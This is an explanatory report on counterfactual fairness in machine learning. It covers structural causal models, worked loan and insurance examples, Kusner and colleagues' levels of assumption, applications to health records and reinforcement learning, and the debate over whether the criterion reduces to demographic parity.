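# Counterfactual fairness and its difficulties in high-dimensional data

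## Protected attributes, causal models and counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction about a person be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another demographic group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for models like those that lenders, insurers and police forces use. To check it, an analyst has to work out what the person's income, schooling or medical history would have been in the other group, which nobody can observe.

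A lender approves loans for anyone who earns at least $50,000 a year and refuses an applicant who earns $45,000. The rule does not mention groups, but the decision could still depend on the applicant's group. If employers in the area pay members of that group less for the same work, the same applicant would have had a higher income in the better-paid group, and the lender might have approved the loan.

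### Variables and the arrows between them

The *protected attribute*, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Statistics cannot determine which characteristics should be protected, and Kusner and colleagues take that choice as given. Here A = 1 for the applicant's group and A = 0 for the other. The remaining entries on the form, such as age, income and debts, are the *covariates*, X. The outcome Y is whether the applicant will repay, and Ŷ is the lender's forecast of Y.

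A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's *descendants* are the variables that can be reached from it by following one or more arrows forward. In the loan example, income is a descendant of A, but age is not, because group membership does not change a person's age. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that fairness research has worked only with graphs that contain no loops, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

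A *mediator*, W, is a covariate that lies on a path from the protected attribute to the outcome and carries some of the attribute's effect. In lending, income is a mediator because group membership affects pay, and pay affects repayment. Mediators can account for most of a disparity. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analysed racial gaps in mortgage denials in New York State, using 89,465 records from 2022, and attributed about 77% of the gap to the indirect pathway, which runs through mediators.

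A mediator can also make a gap hard to interpret. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments, including one that admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. Department was the mediator, since sex influenced where people applied and that affected their chance of admission. Whether this clears the university of discrimination depends on why the women applied where they did, which the admission figures don't show.

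A *confounder*, Z, produces an association between the protected attribute and the outcome that is not an effect of the attribute. In fairness problems, it is associated with the attribute through a common cause and also affects the outcome. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate confounding with a doctor who gives an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to healthy patients. The two treatments work equally well, but patients on the cheap one do better because they were already healthier. Age can be a confounder in lending. If one group arrived in a city more recently than another, its members may be younger on average because of that migration history, and younger people may earn less and default more. Group and repayment are then associated partly through age, even though belonging to a group does not affect anyone's age.

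A graph shows which variables affect which, but leaves open how, and by how much. A *structural causal model* supplies the missing part as equations. Kusner and colleagues, who take the formalism from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, write such a model as a triple (U, V, F):

- V is the set of observed variables.
- U is the set of background variables, which nobody has recorded and which no variable in V causes.
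- F contains one function for each observed variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and from background variables.

Given the functions and the values of U, every observed variable follows. All the chance in the model sits in U. For the loan applicant, with income in thousands of dollars, let one of the functions be

income = 50 − 10A + U.

Belonging to group 1 costs a person 10, and U stands for everything else about the person that bears on pay.

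### Seeing, doing and imagining

An analyst can put three different questions to this model, and in ordinary speech they sound much alike.

One question is how the recorded incomes of the two groups differ. Suppose that U, which includes age here to keep the equation short, averages 0 in group 0 and −4 in group 1 because the members of group 1 are younger. Average income is then 50 in group 0 and 50 − 10 − 4 = 36 in group 1, a gap of 14. Anyone with enough payroll records could calculate this gap without a causal model.

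Another question is what would happen on average if someone could set the attribute from outside. Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = 1), which means replacing whatever normally determines A with the value 1 for the whole population and leaving every other equation unchanged. Moving everyone from A = 0 to A = 1 lowers average income by only 10, because people keep their ages and everything else in U. The other 4 in the observed gap is spurious, meaning that no effect of the attribute produced it. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) defines the spurious effect on the probability of an outcome in the same way, as the observed difference between groups minus the difference under intervention.

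Kaddour and colleagues give an everyday example of the difference between seeing and doing. A barista can learn the pressure in an espresso machine's boiler by reading its barometer, but breaking the barometer so that it reads zero doesn't change the pressure.

The last question is what one particular applicant would have earned in the other group. This cannot be determined from an average, because an average loss of 10 could mean that everybody lost 10, or that half the group lost 20 and the rest lost nothing. Kusner and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a model discriminates strongly against half the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half, yet its average effect can be zero. They conclude that a guarantee about averages is too weak for fairness, and that denying that such cancelling occurs is already a claim about individual counterfactuals. The income equation also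 contains such a claim, since it subtracts the same 10 from everybody in group 1.

Following Pearl, Kaddour and colleagues arrange the three questions as a ladder, with seeing at the bottom, doing in the middle and imagining at the top. A model sufficient to answer questions on one rung is also sufficient for those below it, but generally not for those above. Even a perfect record of what happened to both groups may therefore not determine what an intervention would do, and even perfect knowledge of interventions may not determine what would have happened to a given person.

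### Working out one applicant's counterfactual

Given a structural causal model, the calculation for an individual takes three steps.

1. *Abduction*: use what is known about the person to infer the person's background variables. The applicant has A = 1 and an income of 45, so 45 = 50 − 10 + U, and U = 5.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for the attribute with the value of interest, here A = 0, and leave the other equations as they are.
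3. *Prediction*: run the altered model forward with the inferred background. Income becomes 50 − 0 + 5 = 55.

The applicant's counterfactual income is $55,000, which is above the lender's $50,000 threshold. If this equation is right, the lender refused an applicant who would have received the loan as a member of the other group, even though the lender's rule doesn't use group membership.

Abduction gave a single number here because the equation had only one unknown. Usually the evidence is consistent with several values of U, and abduction then yields a probability distribution over them. Suppose the form asked only for an income band, and the applicant ticked 40 to 50. U could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and the counterfactual income anywhere from 50 to 60, with probabilities that depend on how common each value of U is. Abduction also formally distinguishes counterfactuals from interventions,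 the top two rungs of the ladder. Kaddour and colleagues explain that an intervention uses the distribution of background variables in the whole population, while a counterfactual uses their distribution given what actually happened to this person.

Comparing the applicant with someone from the other group who earns the same does not measure a counterfactual effect, because the two people have different backgrounds, U. A member of group 0 who earns 45 has U = −5, because 45 = 50 + U. The applicant from group 1 has U = 5 and reached the same income despite a penalty of 10. If a lender scored people on U itself, an analyst who compared people of equal income would report that group membership changes the score by 10. Yet neither person's score would change in the other group, since each person's U would stay the same. Kusner and colleagues use the equation X = A + U to show more generally that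 an effect among people who share the same covariates can differ from zero even when every individual's counterfactual effect is exactly zero.

A prior objection is that "setting" someone's race or sex may be meaningless. Tang and colleagues observe that nobody can run a randomized trial on such a deeply rooted property. Kusner and colleagues grant that the matter is controversial but think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a set of narrower interventions, which may each be feasible alone, though nobody could carry them all out together. Experimenters have carried out some of these, for instance by randomizing the names on job applications to change the race that employers perceive.

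This reply preserves the concept but leaves it ambiguous. If the intervention changes only how the loan officer perceives the applicant, the income on the form is still 45 and the lender still refuses. If it changes the applicant's group from birth, including the effects on schooling and pay, the income is 55 and the lender approves. The income equation describes the second intervention. Anyone who asks about "the same person in another group" has to specify which intervention they mean before calculating the outcome.

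### Criteria that need no causal model

Most fairness criteria in machine learning either use only associations, the bottom rung of the ladder of causation, or are not defined in terms of the ladder. This report compares counterfactual fairness with three of them.

*Fairness through unawareness* requires that a model not explicitly use the protected attribute. The lender's income rule satisfies this requirement, but other covariates can carry the same information, as income does here.

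*Demographic parity* requires that the model give positive predictions at the same rate in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). If the lender approves 40% of one group, it must approve 40% of the other. Tang and colleagues object that the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor when the true outcome differs between groups for acceptable reasons.

*Equalized odds* allows for such differences by comparing people with the same true outcome. The approval rate must be the same for every group among those who would repay, and the same for every group among those who would default. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) must be equal for all groups a at each value of y.

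An analyst can test demographic parity and equalized odds with a table of A, Y and Ŷ, which makes them much easier to test than any criterion that requires abduction. But the table doesn't show how its data arose. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) points out that a model can satisfy demographic parity while the discriminatory mechanisms that generated its data remain intact.

### When the record has hundreds of variables

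The loan example has one covariate that responds to the attribute, and so one equation to get right, but medical data can have many more. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) studies the prediction of heart attacks, which doctors tend to miss or diagnose late in women because women's symptoms often differ from the pattern doctors expect. The records come from a large urban medical centre with about 5.3 million patients. Each patient's history can include diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and laboratory tests, and the researchers use a neural network to condense it into a list of 768 numbers. Sex is the attribute A, a heart attack is the outcome Y, race and the frequency of a patient's contacts with the health system are the confounders Z, and all 768 numbers are mediators W.

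Data of this kind are *high-dimensional*, meaning they have so many covariates relative to the number of people that ordinary estimates become unreliable. No fixed number of covariates marks the boundary, but the clearest cases have at least about as many covariates as people. An analyst who fits a linear equation with 768 coefficients to the records of 500 patients will find infinitely many sets of coefficients that match the records perfectly but give different predictions for the next patient.

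Even a hospital with millions of patients has this problem. Twenty-three yes-or-no entries allow about 8.4 million combinations, more than the hospital has patients, and a full record has far more than 23 entries. A doctor who wants to compare a woman with men whose records otherwise match hers in every detail will usually find none.

The three-step calculation also takes more work. Kashyap and colleagues remark that most clinical variables could be causal descendants of the protected attribute. If the patient had been a man, the doctors might have ordered different tests, which might have led to different prescriptions, which might have changed later results. The loan example used an equation for income. For this patient, an analyst would need an equation for each of the affected entries and would have to infer the background variables in all of them from a single medical history.

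## What counterfactual fairness requires of a model

The lender in the loan example refused an applicant who earned $45,000 and would have earned $55,000 in the other group. Kusner and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general definition. A predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for anyone with covariates x and protected attribute a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

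for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Here Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction the person would get if someone set the attribute to a′, left the background variables U as they are, and let income and everything else follow from the equations. In words: given everything on this person's form, each possible prediction must be as likely had the person belonged to the other group as it is now.

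For the loan applicant, abduction gave U = 5 with certainty. The probability of approval is therefore 0 on the left side and 1 on the right, so the income rule is not counterfactually fair. A lender who approved everyone whose U is at least 0 would approve this applicant in either group.

The definition does not require accuracy, so a lender who refuses everybody satisfies it. It also compares probabilities, not individual results. If a lender decides by coin toss, and the tosses in the actual and counterfactual worlds are independent, an applicant might be approved in one world and refused in the other, but the chance of approval is one half in both. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the same prediction in both worlds with certainty. They preferred the looser one, partly because they doubted that such independent randomness is unfair. The two versions are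 equivalent whenever the predictor is a fixed function of U.

### Why equal averages are not enough

The condition "given X = x and A = a" appears on both sides of the definition because it is the evidence for abduction. Without it, U would range over the whole population, and the requirement would weaken to a statement about averages:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)).

This weaker requirement has a real attraction. It says nothing about how one person's outcomes in two worlds relate to each other, which nobody can ever observe. But it allows discrimination in opposite directions to cancel out. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example with two equally common kinds of people:

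| Background | Prediction if A = 0 | Prediction if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Half the population gets a prediction of 1 whichever group everyone is assigned to, so the average effect of the attribute is zero, even though every person would get the opposite prediction in the other group.

The evidence in the definition doesn't include the decision the person received. Judea Pearl and co-authors had earlier proposed measuring the probability that the decision would have been different, given x, a and the actual decision. Kusner and colleagues think that measure suits an audit of an existing procedure. Someone still designing a predictor can't use its output as evidence about a person's background.

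### How leaving out the attribute can create unfairness

An insurer wants to predict drivers' accident rates, Y. It can't observe how aggressively a person drives, U, but it does know how strongly the person prefers red cars, X. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. Kusner and colleagues write this as

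X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Take α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 3, with half the drivers in each group and a variance of 1 for U. An insurer that leaves out race would fit a straight line that predicts Y from X alone. The slope of the best-fitting line is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = βγVar(U) / (α²Var(A) + β²Var(U)) = 3 / (4 × ¼ + 1) = 1.5.

Belonging to group 1 raises X by 2, so it raises the same driver's predicted accident rate by 3. The insurer would therefore charge that group more, even though race has no bearing on accidents in this example and is not an input to the model.

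If the insurer includes race, the best-fitting equation is Ŷ = 3X − 6A. Substituting X = 2A + U gives 3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U, and race cancels out. The insurer has to use race to remove its influence on X.

This works only because race doesn't affect the outcome. Kusner and colleagues contrast it with a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Segregated housing ties race to neighbourhood, X, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so X now affects recorded arrests, Y. If Y = 3U + X, which equals 4U + 2A, a regression on X and A reproduces Y exactly, so its predictions depend on race as the arrest records do.

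### Which inputs are safe

The insurer needed the right equation to make race cancel out. Kusner and colleagues prove a simpler sufficient condition: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps of the counterfactual calculation. Let W* be the non-descendants that the predictor uses.

1. Abduction uses the same evidence, X = x and A = a, on both sides of the definition. It therefore gives the same distribution of U on both sides.
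2. Action replaces the equation for A and no other.
3. In prediction, neither A nor any descendant of A enters the equations that determine W*. For any given U, then, W* has the same value whether A is a or a′, and so does any function g(W*). Averaging over the same distribution of U gives the same probabilities on both sides.

No observed variable causes the background variables U, so they are also non-descendants, and any function of U is counterfactually fair. The converse of the lemma is false, since the insurer's equation 3X − 6A is fair even though it uses race and a descendant of race.

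The lemma also permits some inputs that look suspicious. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect, so a predictor could use it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of protected attributes is then incomplete, because it should normally include the causes of any attribute on it. For variables that affect both the attribute and the prediction, Loftus and colleagues similarly say that anyone who thinks their influence is unfair should protect them too. Whether a predictor passes therefore depends on both the graph and the choice of protected attributes.

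### Three levels of assumption

To apply the lemma, an analyst needs non-descendants that help predict the outcome. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last.

- *Level 1* uses only recorded covariates that the attribute does not affect. The analyst must know which covariates are descendants of A, but needs no equations. On the loan form, this rules out income and leaves age.
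- *Level 2* adds latent variables, which are unrecorded causes that the analyst postulates from knowledge of the field. A student's knowledge, for example, affects exam scores. The scores don't reveal it exactly, so the model supplies a probability distribution for it given x and a.
- *Level 3* makes each covariate an exact function of its causes and a latent term. The usual choice is to add an error to a function of the observed causes. Subtracting that function from the recorded value leaves the error, which the predictor can use. The income equation is a model of this kind, and the applicant's error is 5.

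Level 3 extracts the most information from the covariates, but it makes a strong claim about individuals. Under the income equation, everyone in group 1 who earns 45 would earn 55 in group 0. Ricardo Silva, who co-authored the 2017 paper, later corrected several misreadings of the levels in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He notes that the 2017 paper used models with a single error term as an illustration and did not make them part of the definition.

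Silva, who rejects the main claim of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), also objects to its treatment of Level 1 as fairness through unawareness. On the loan form, unawareness removes only the group, while Level 1 also removes income.

At Level 2, a modeller can mistake a mathematical construction for a cause. An algorithm can often combine A and X into a number that is statistically independent of A, but independence doesn't make that number a real feature of the person that helped to produce X. Silva stresses that latent variables have to come from explicit domain knowledge. Kusner and colleagues' own analysis of police stops shows why this matters. They took 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014 and postulated a latent factor, independent of race, that influenced searches, arrests and the use of force, which they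 labelled "Criminality". Within that model, a prediction based on the factor is fair by construction. But they did not claim that the model had a solid theoretical basis, and without one the label is weak evidence of what the factor measures.

### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues' procedure for training a fair predictor, called FairLearning, takes a causal model as given and then works as follows.

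1. For each person in the training data, draw m values of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that abduction gives for that person. Where no formula for this distribution exists, the analyst can use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution.
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each with one of the drawn values of U.
3. Fit a predictor g that takes as inputs only U and the covariates that are not descendants of A. Choose its parameters to minimise the error in predicting Y across all the copies. The predictor can be anything from a simple regression to a neural network.
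4. For a new person, find the distribution of U from that person's x and a, and report the average of g over it.

The applicant who ticked an income band of 40 to 50 could have a U anywhere from 0 to 10. With m = 3, the draws might be 2, 5 and 9. The training data would then contain three copies of this applicant with the same repayment record but different values of U.

The protected attribute is not an input to g, but abduction uses it in training and again for each new person. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's group therefore can't make a prediction for that applicant unless it uses a Level 1 predictor. Loftus and colleagues avoid using the causal model's equation for the outcome Y to make predictions, because Y is unknown when the prediction is needed. The training data alone can show how U relates to Y.

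FairLearning does not check whether the causal model is correct. If the model is wrong, the algorithm still returns a predictor, but that predictor is fair only under the model's assumptions.

### Why Level 1 leaves little in a health record

Level 1 is the safest option because it needs no equations, but in medicine it leaves very few features for a model to use. *A Counterfactual Fair Model for Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Deconfounder* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2023) presents a causal graph of a patient's whole history. Demographics have arrows to the clinical features and outcome of every encounter with the health system, and earlier encounters affect later ones. Every test result and diagnosis is therefore a descendant of the protected attribute. If the attribute is sex, a Level 1 predictor of heart attacks could use the patient's age and race, but would have to ignore blood pressure,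 cholesterol and all previous diagnoses.

Liu and colleagues instead use latent medical factors such as genotype and lifestyle habits, which is a Level 2 approach. They train a neural network to infer these factors from the record in a form independent of demographics. Their assumption is easier to accept for some factors than for others. If social expectations about men and women influence smoking or diet, those habits are descendants of sex, and a predictor that used them would not be counterfactually fair.

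Their second network predicts the outcome from the demographics, the latent factors and the recorded features. To make it fair, they change the demographics in the input but leave the recorded features as they were, and penalise the network if its prediction changes. The penalty therefore discourages direct use of sex or race, but does not address their effects on the recorded tests and diagnoses.

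### The law school illustration

Kusner and colleagues' main demonstration uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict a student's average first-year grade. The protected attributes are race and sex, and the other covariates are the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They believe that race and sex affect GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade, so Level 1 has no inputs.

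In the Level 2 model, a student's knowledge, K, affects GPA, LSAT and the first-year grade, as do race and sex. K is assumed to be normally distributed and independent of race and sex. It is estimated from the data, and the first-year grade is then predicted from K alone.

For Level 3, they use additive errors:

GPA = b₁ + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + e₁

LSAT = b₂ + (effect of race) + (effect of sex) + e₂

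They fit each equation, subtract the fitted value from the student's actual score, and predict the first-year grade from the two residuals. A student with a modest GPA can have a large GPA residual, e₁, if the model predicts an even lower GPA for students of the same race and sex.

Kusner and colleagues trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. They report the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error and gives extra weight to large ones.

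| Predictor | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | errors e₁ and e₂ | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | latent knowledge K | 0.929 |

The Level 3 predictor's error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and the Level 2 predictor's is about 6% higher. The comparison doesn't include a constant guess, which would also be counterfactually fair, so it is hard to tell from these seemingly small increases how much useful information the fair predictors kept.

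Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the full and unaware models were counterfactually fair. They assumed that the Level 2 model was true, used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and again with a different race or sex, and compared the predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Neither model's predictions changed much when sex changed, because the fitted Level 2 model had only a weak link between sex and the two scores.

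This test can detect only the unfairness that the fitted model represents. If racially unequal schooling affects what students know before they apply, knowledge is a descendant of race, and a predictor that uses it is unfair. The test would not reveal this, because the model that generates the counterfactual students assumes that race has no effect on knowledge. Kusner and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that machine-learning researchers usually evaluate causal methods with simulations in which the assumed model is true, to see how the methods behave with limited data. That is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it provides no evidence that the model describes real students.

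The example is also small, with two protected attributes, two scores and one outcome, so a reader can examine each arrow and argue about it. Nobody could do the same for the 768 numbers that summarise each patient in Kashyap and colleagues' heart attack study.

### What happens after the prediction

Counterfactual fairness constrains a model's predictions, so people can still fare unequally afterwards. Kusner and colleagues discuss a bank that makes business loans fairly to men and women while customers continue to avoid women's businesses. They say the criterion covers only the bank's decision, though they hope that fair decisions will weaken such discrimination over time.

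*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the fairness of a decision from the fairness of its result. In its example, Nancy scored 59 on an admission test and would have scored 50 as a man. The admission decision is counterfactually fair if her chance of getting in is the same in both cases, and the outcome is counterfactually fair if her chance of graduating with honours is the same. Equal treatment often fails to produce equal results. A training programme may admit people fairly and still help some of them less because they lack transport or have to care for relatives. In data from one such programme, Bian and colleagues found that the chance of getting an internship was almost 20% lower for one demographic group than for another.

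Bian and colleagues also show when a rule can be fair in both respects. For yes-or-no decisions, they first compare people with the same covariates from different groups. A doubly fair rule exists only if neither group does better both when admitted and when refused. Suppose that among otherwise similar people, men do better than women by 20 points if admitted, and women do better than men by 10 points if refused. Admitting everyone with probability 1/3 makes the average results equal, because 20 × 1/3 = 10 × 2/3. If men did better in both cases, no common probability of admission could equalise the results. Bian and colleagues prove that a doubly fair rule is essentially unique where it exists, and they extend the result to counterfactual fairness.

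People may change their behaviour in response to a predictor. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies counterfactual fairness to a person's future outcome, Y′, instead of the prediction. In its example, an applicant can repay a loan but could not have done so as a member of another group. A counterfactually fair lender approves the loan with the same probability in both worlds. If the applicant gets the loan in both, their credit score is damaged in the world where they can't repay.

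Zuo and colleagues then prove that the two requirements can conflict. In their example, the outcome is Y = U₁ + U₂ + A, where A is either 1 or −1, and the predictor is Ŷ = U₁ + U₂. This predictor is counterfactually fair because it uses only the background variables U₁ and U₂. To improve their predictions, people raise each of these variables by its weight in the predictor, which is 1. Everyone's outcome rises by 2, so the gap of 2 between the world where A is 1 and the world where A is −1 remains. They prove the same result for every counterfactually fair predictor, provided that the original outcomes differ between the worlds and people's responses depend only on their background and their prediction.

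Their remedy equalizes future outcomes by giving people different predictions, and therefore different incentives. The new predictor includes the square of the outcome the person would have had in the other group. In the example, the right weight on that square is one quarter. For someone with U₁ + U₂ = 2, the outcome is 1 in one group and 3 in the other. In the group where the outcome is 1, the prediction is 3²/4 = 2.25, and the person gains enough from effort to raise each trait by 1.5, which brings the outcome to 4. In the group where the outcome is 3, the prediction is only 0.25, and the person raises each trait by 0.5, which also brings the outcome to 4.

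In a simulation with 1,000 people and ten features, this kind of predictor removed the future gap completely, while a counterfactually fair predictor did not reduce it. Complete removal is guaranteed when the causal model is linear and the analyst knows how strongly people respond to predictions. Zuo and colleagues also define a relaxed version, which requires only that the gap shrink.

### Sequences of decisions

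Many systems make repeated decisions about the same person. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from experience which decisions lead to the best results over time. Given the person's history so far, the probability of each possible decision at every step must be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. The comparison holds earlier decisions fixed, even though a biased system might have made different ones for a member of the other group.

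Wang and colleagues' motivating case is PowerED, a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week an algorithm chose between a short automated call, a longer recorded one and a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor, based partly on the pain that patients reported. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite greater sensitivity to pain. An algorithm that doesn't account for this difference could give these patients less time with counsellors.

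The attribute's influence builds up from week to week. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers reported pain by 1 point every week, and that half of any difference in one week's report carries over to the next. A patient in group 1 who reports 5 in the first week would have reported 6 in group 0. If the same patient reports 4 in the second week, the counterfactual report is 5.5, because that week's effect adds 1 point and the carryover from the first week adds half a point. An analyst who corrected only for the second week's effect would get 5. The calculation therefore has to start with the first week and move forward.

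Wang and colleagues then give the decision rule a list of the patient's states under every value of the attribute, here 5.5 for group 0 and 4 for group 1. If the estimates are right, the list is the same whichever group the patient actually belongs to, so a rule that uses only the list is counterfactually fair. To compute the list, they assume additive errors, which they relate to Level 3.

In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) replace additive errors with the weaker assumption that a single background variable drives each measurement, and that a higher value of it always means a higher measurement. A patient then keeps the same rank in the actual and counterfactual worlds, so someone at the 70th percentile of reported pain among comparable patients in one group would be at the 70th percentile in the other.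 They applied the method to the records of 207 PowerED patients and estimated how often each rule's decision for a patient would change if the patient belonged to another group.

| Decision rule | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves the attribute out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

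Leaving out the attribute, as the trial did, removes much of the unfairness but not all of it. For sex, this works slightly better than the new method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores, so estimating counterfactuals would add more error than it removes. The data provide little evidence about how much fairness reduces the benefit, because even a rule that chose at random achieved nearly the same estimated benefit as the others, and the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

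These percentages have the same weakness as the law school test. Nobody knows the patients' true counterfactual pain scores, so Zhang and colleagues measured unfairness with estimates from their own method. The analysis also used only two measurements per week, pain and how much it interfered with daily life. The method usually needs a separate set of models for each measurement, and Zhang and colleagues list the amount of computation needed for many measurements as one of its limitations.

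## How counterfactual fairness relates to group criteria and accuracy

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity. If they are right, an auditor could check for counterfactual fairness by comparing approval rates across groups, without a causal model.

### The argument for equivalence

Their argument assumes that the background variables U are independent of the protected attribute A. They defend this partly by citing published causal graphs, in which no arrow leads into U or A. They also argue on ethical grounds that U should represent what is within a person's control, which shouldn't depend on race or sex.

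Under this assumption, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity:

1. Counterfactual fairness holds for each person in group a. Averaged over the whole group, its predictions therefore have the same distribution as the predictions it would get if its attribute were a′.
2. Because U is independent of A, both groups have the same mix of background variables. The predictions that group a would get with attribute a′ therefore have the same distribution as those that group a′ actually gets.
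3. The two groups' actual predictions then have the same distribution, which is demographic parity.

For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity. They define a "latent variable" u, whose value for each person is that person's prediction, and a new predictor that outputs u. Parity makes u independent of A. Since the new predictor depends only on u, changing A with u fixed leaves the prediction unchanged.

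Rosenblatt and Witter also compared several predictors on the law school data. Two simple ones adjust the output of an ordinary regression. One standardises each student's prediction within their group. The other finds the student's percentile within the group and assigns the prediction at that percentile of the whole population. They then tested whether predictions differed among four groups defined by race and sex, with a small p-value being evidence of a difference.

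| Predictor | p-value |
|---|---|
| Percentile adjustment | 0.998 |
| Standardisation | 0.983 |
| Level 2 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Regression on all inputs | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

The simple methods were also slightly more accurate than Level 2, though less accurate than Level 3. The Level 3 residuals are supposed to be background variables, but they also differed between groups. Either the additive equations are wrong, or the students' backgrounds are associated with race and sex. A group comparison can therefore reveal a poor causal model, though it can't show that a model is right.

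Rosenblatt and Witter also object that Levels 2 and 3 reorder students within a group, while their simple methods keep the regression's order. Silva replies that there is little reason to preserve this order. In the law school data, even the regression's ranking agrees poorly with the ranking by actual first-year grades.

### Where the equivalence fails

Counterfactual fairness doesn't imply parity if U and A are associated. In the loan example, U averages 0 in group 0 and −4 in group 1, whose members are younger. A lender who approves everyone with U of at least 0 is counterfactually fair, but will approve a smaller share of group 1 if U has the same spread in both groups. Silva draws three causal graphs, and counterfactual fairness guarantees parity in only one of them. Another includes covariates that the attribute does not affect, such as age in lending. A counterfactually fair predictor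 may use age, and its predictions will then differ between groups of different average age.

Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, even when the background variables U are independent of the protected attribute A. Loftus and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of people, in which everyone would get the opposite prediction if they belonged to the other group. The predictor still satisfies demographic parity because half of each group gets a prediction of 1.

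Silva gives a less contrived case. Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution in each group and nothing confounds group and score. The predictor is the score standardised within the group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the person's group. This predictor satisfies parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that the same people would get in the two groups. For someone with Ŷ = 1, the counterfactual prediction has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². It is certain to remain 1 if ρ = 1, but if ρ = 0.5 it averages 0.5 and could be well above or below that. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody has a score in both groups.

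An equation such as income = 50 − 10A + U fixes ρ at 1, because changing A shifts everyone's income by the same amount. Under that assumption, standardised income depends only on U, so it is counterfactually fair. This conclusion depends on the causal assumption as well as on parity.

The dispute is about when the causal model is chosen. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that a predictor with parity can violate counterfactual fairness under a given causal model. In their theorem, they avoid this by building a model to suit the predictor. But that model's latent variable is only a relabelled prediction, which Silva warns against mistaking for a cause. Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Parity is therefore only a one-way test. If U is independent of A and is the predictor's only input, a predictor that fails parity cannot be counterfactually fair.

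### Matching the group criterion to the source of bias

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the right group criterion to test depends on how bias entered the data. Besides parity and equalized odds, they consider *calibration*, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group: P(Y = 1 | A = a, Ŷ = ŷ) must be equal for all a.

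| How bias enters | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects which crimes police record, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Illness and social status both affect who gets a laboratory test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Finances and group both affect who becomes a bank's customer | Calibration |

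The laboratory example shows why selection matters. Suppose illness is equally common among rich and poor people. Doctors test everyone who is ill, half of the healthy rich and a tenth of the healthy poor. Among those tested, poor people are more often ill. A predictor based on a symptom that status doesn't affect will therefore predict illness more often for the poor, and fail parity. But the predictor satisfies equalized odds, because the symptom is equally common among ill people in both groups and among healthy people in both groups.

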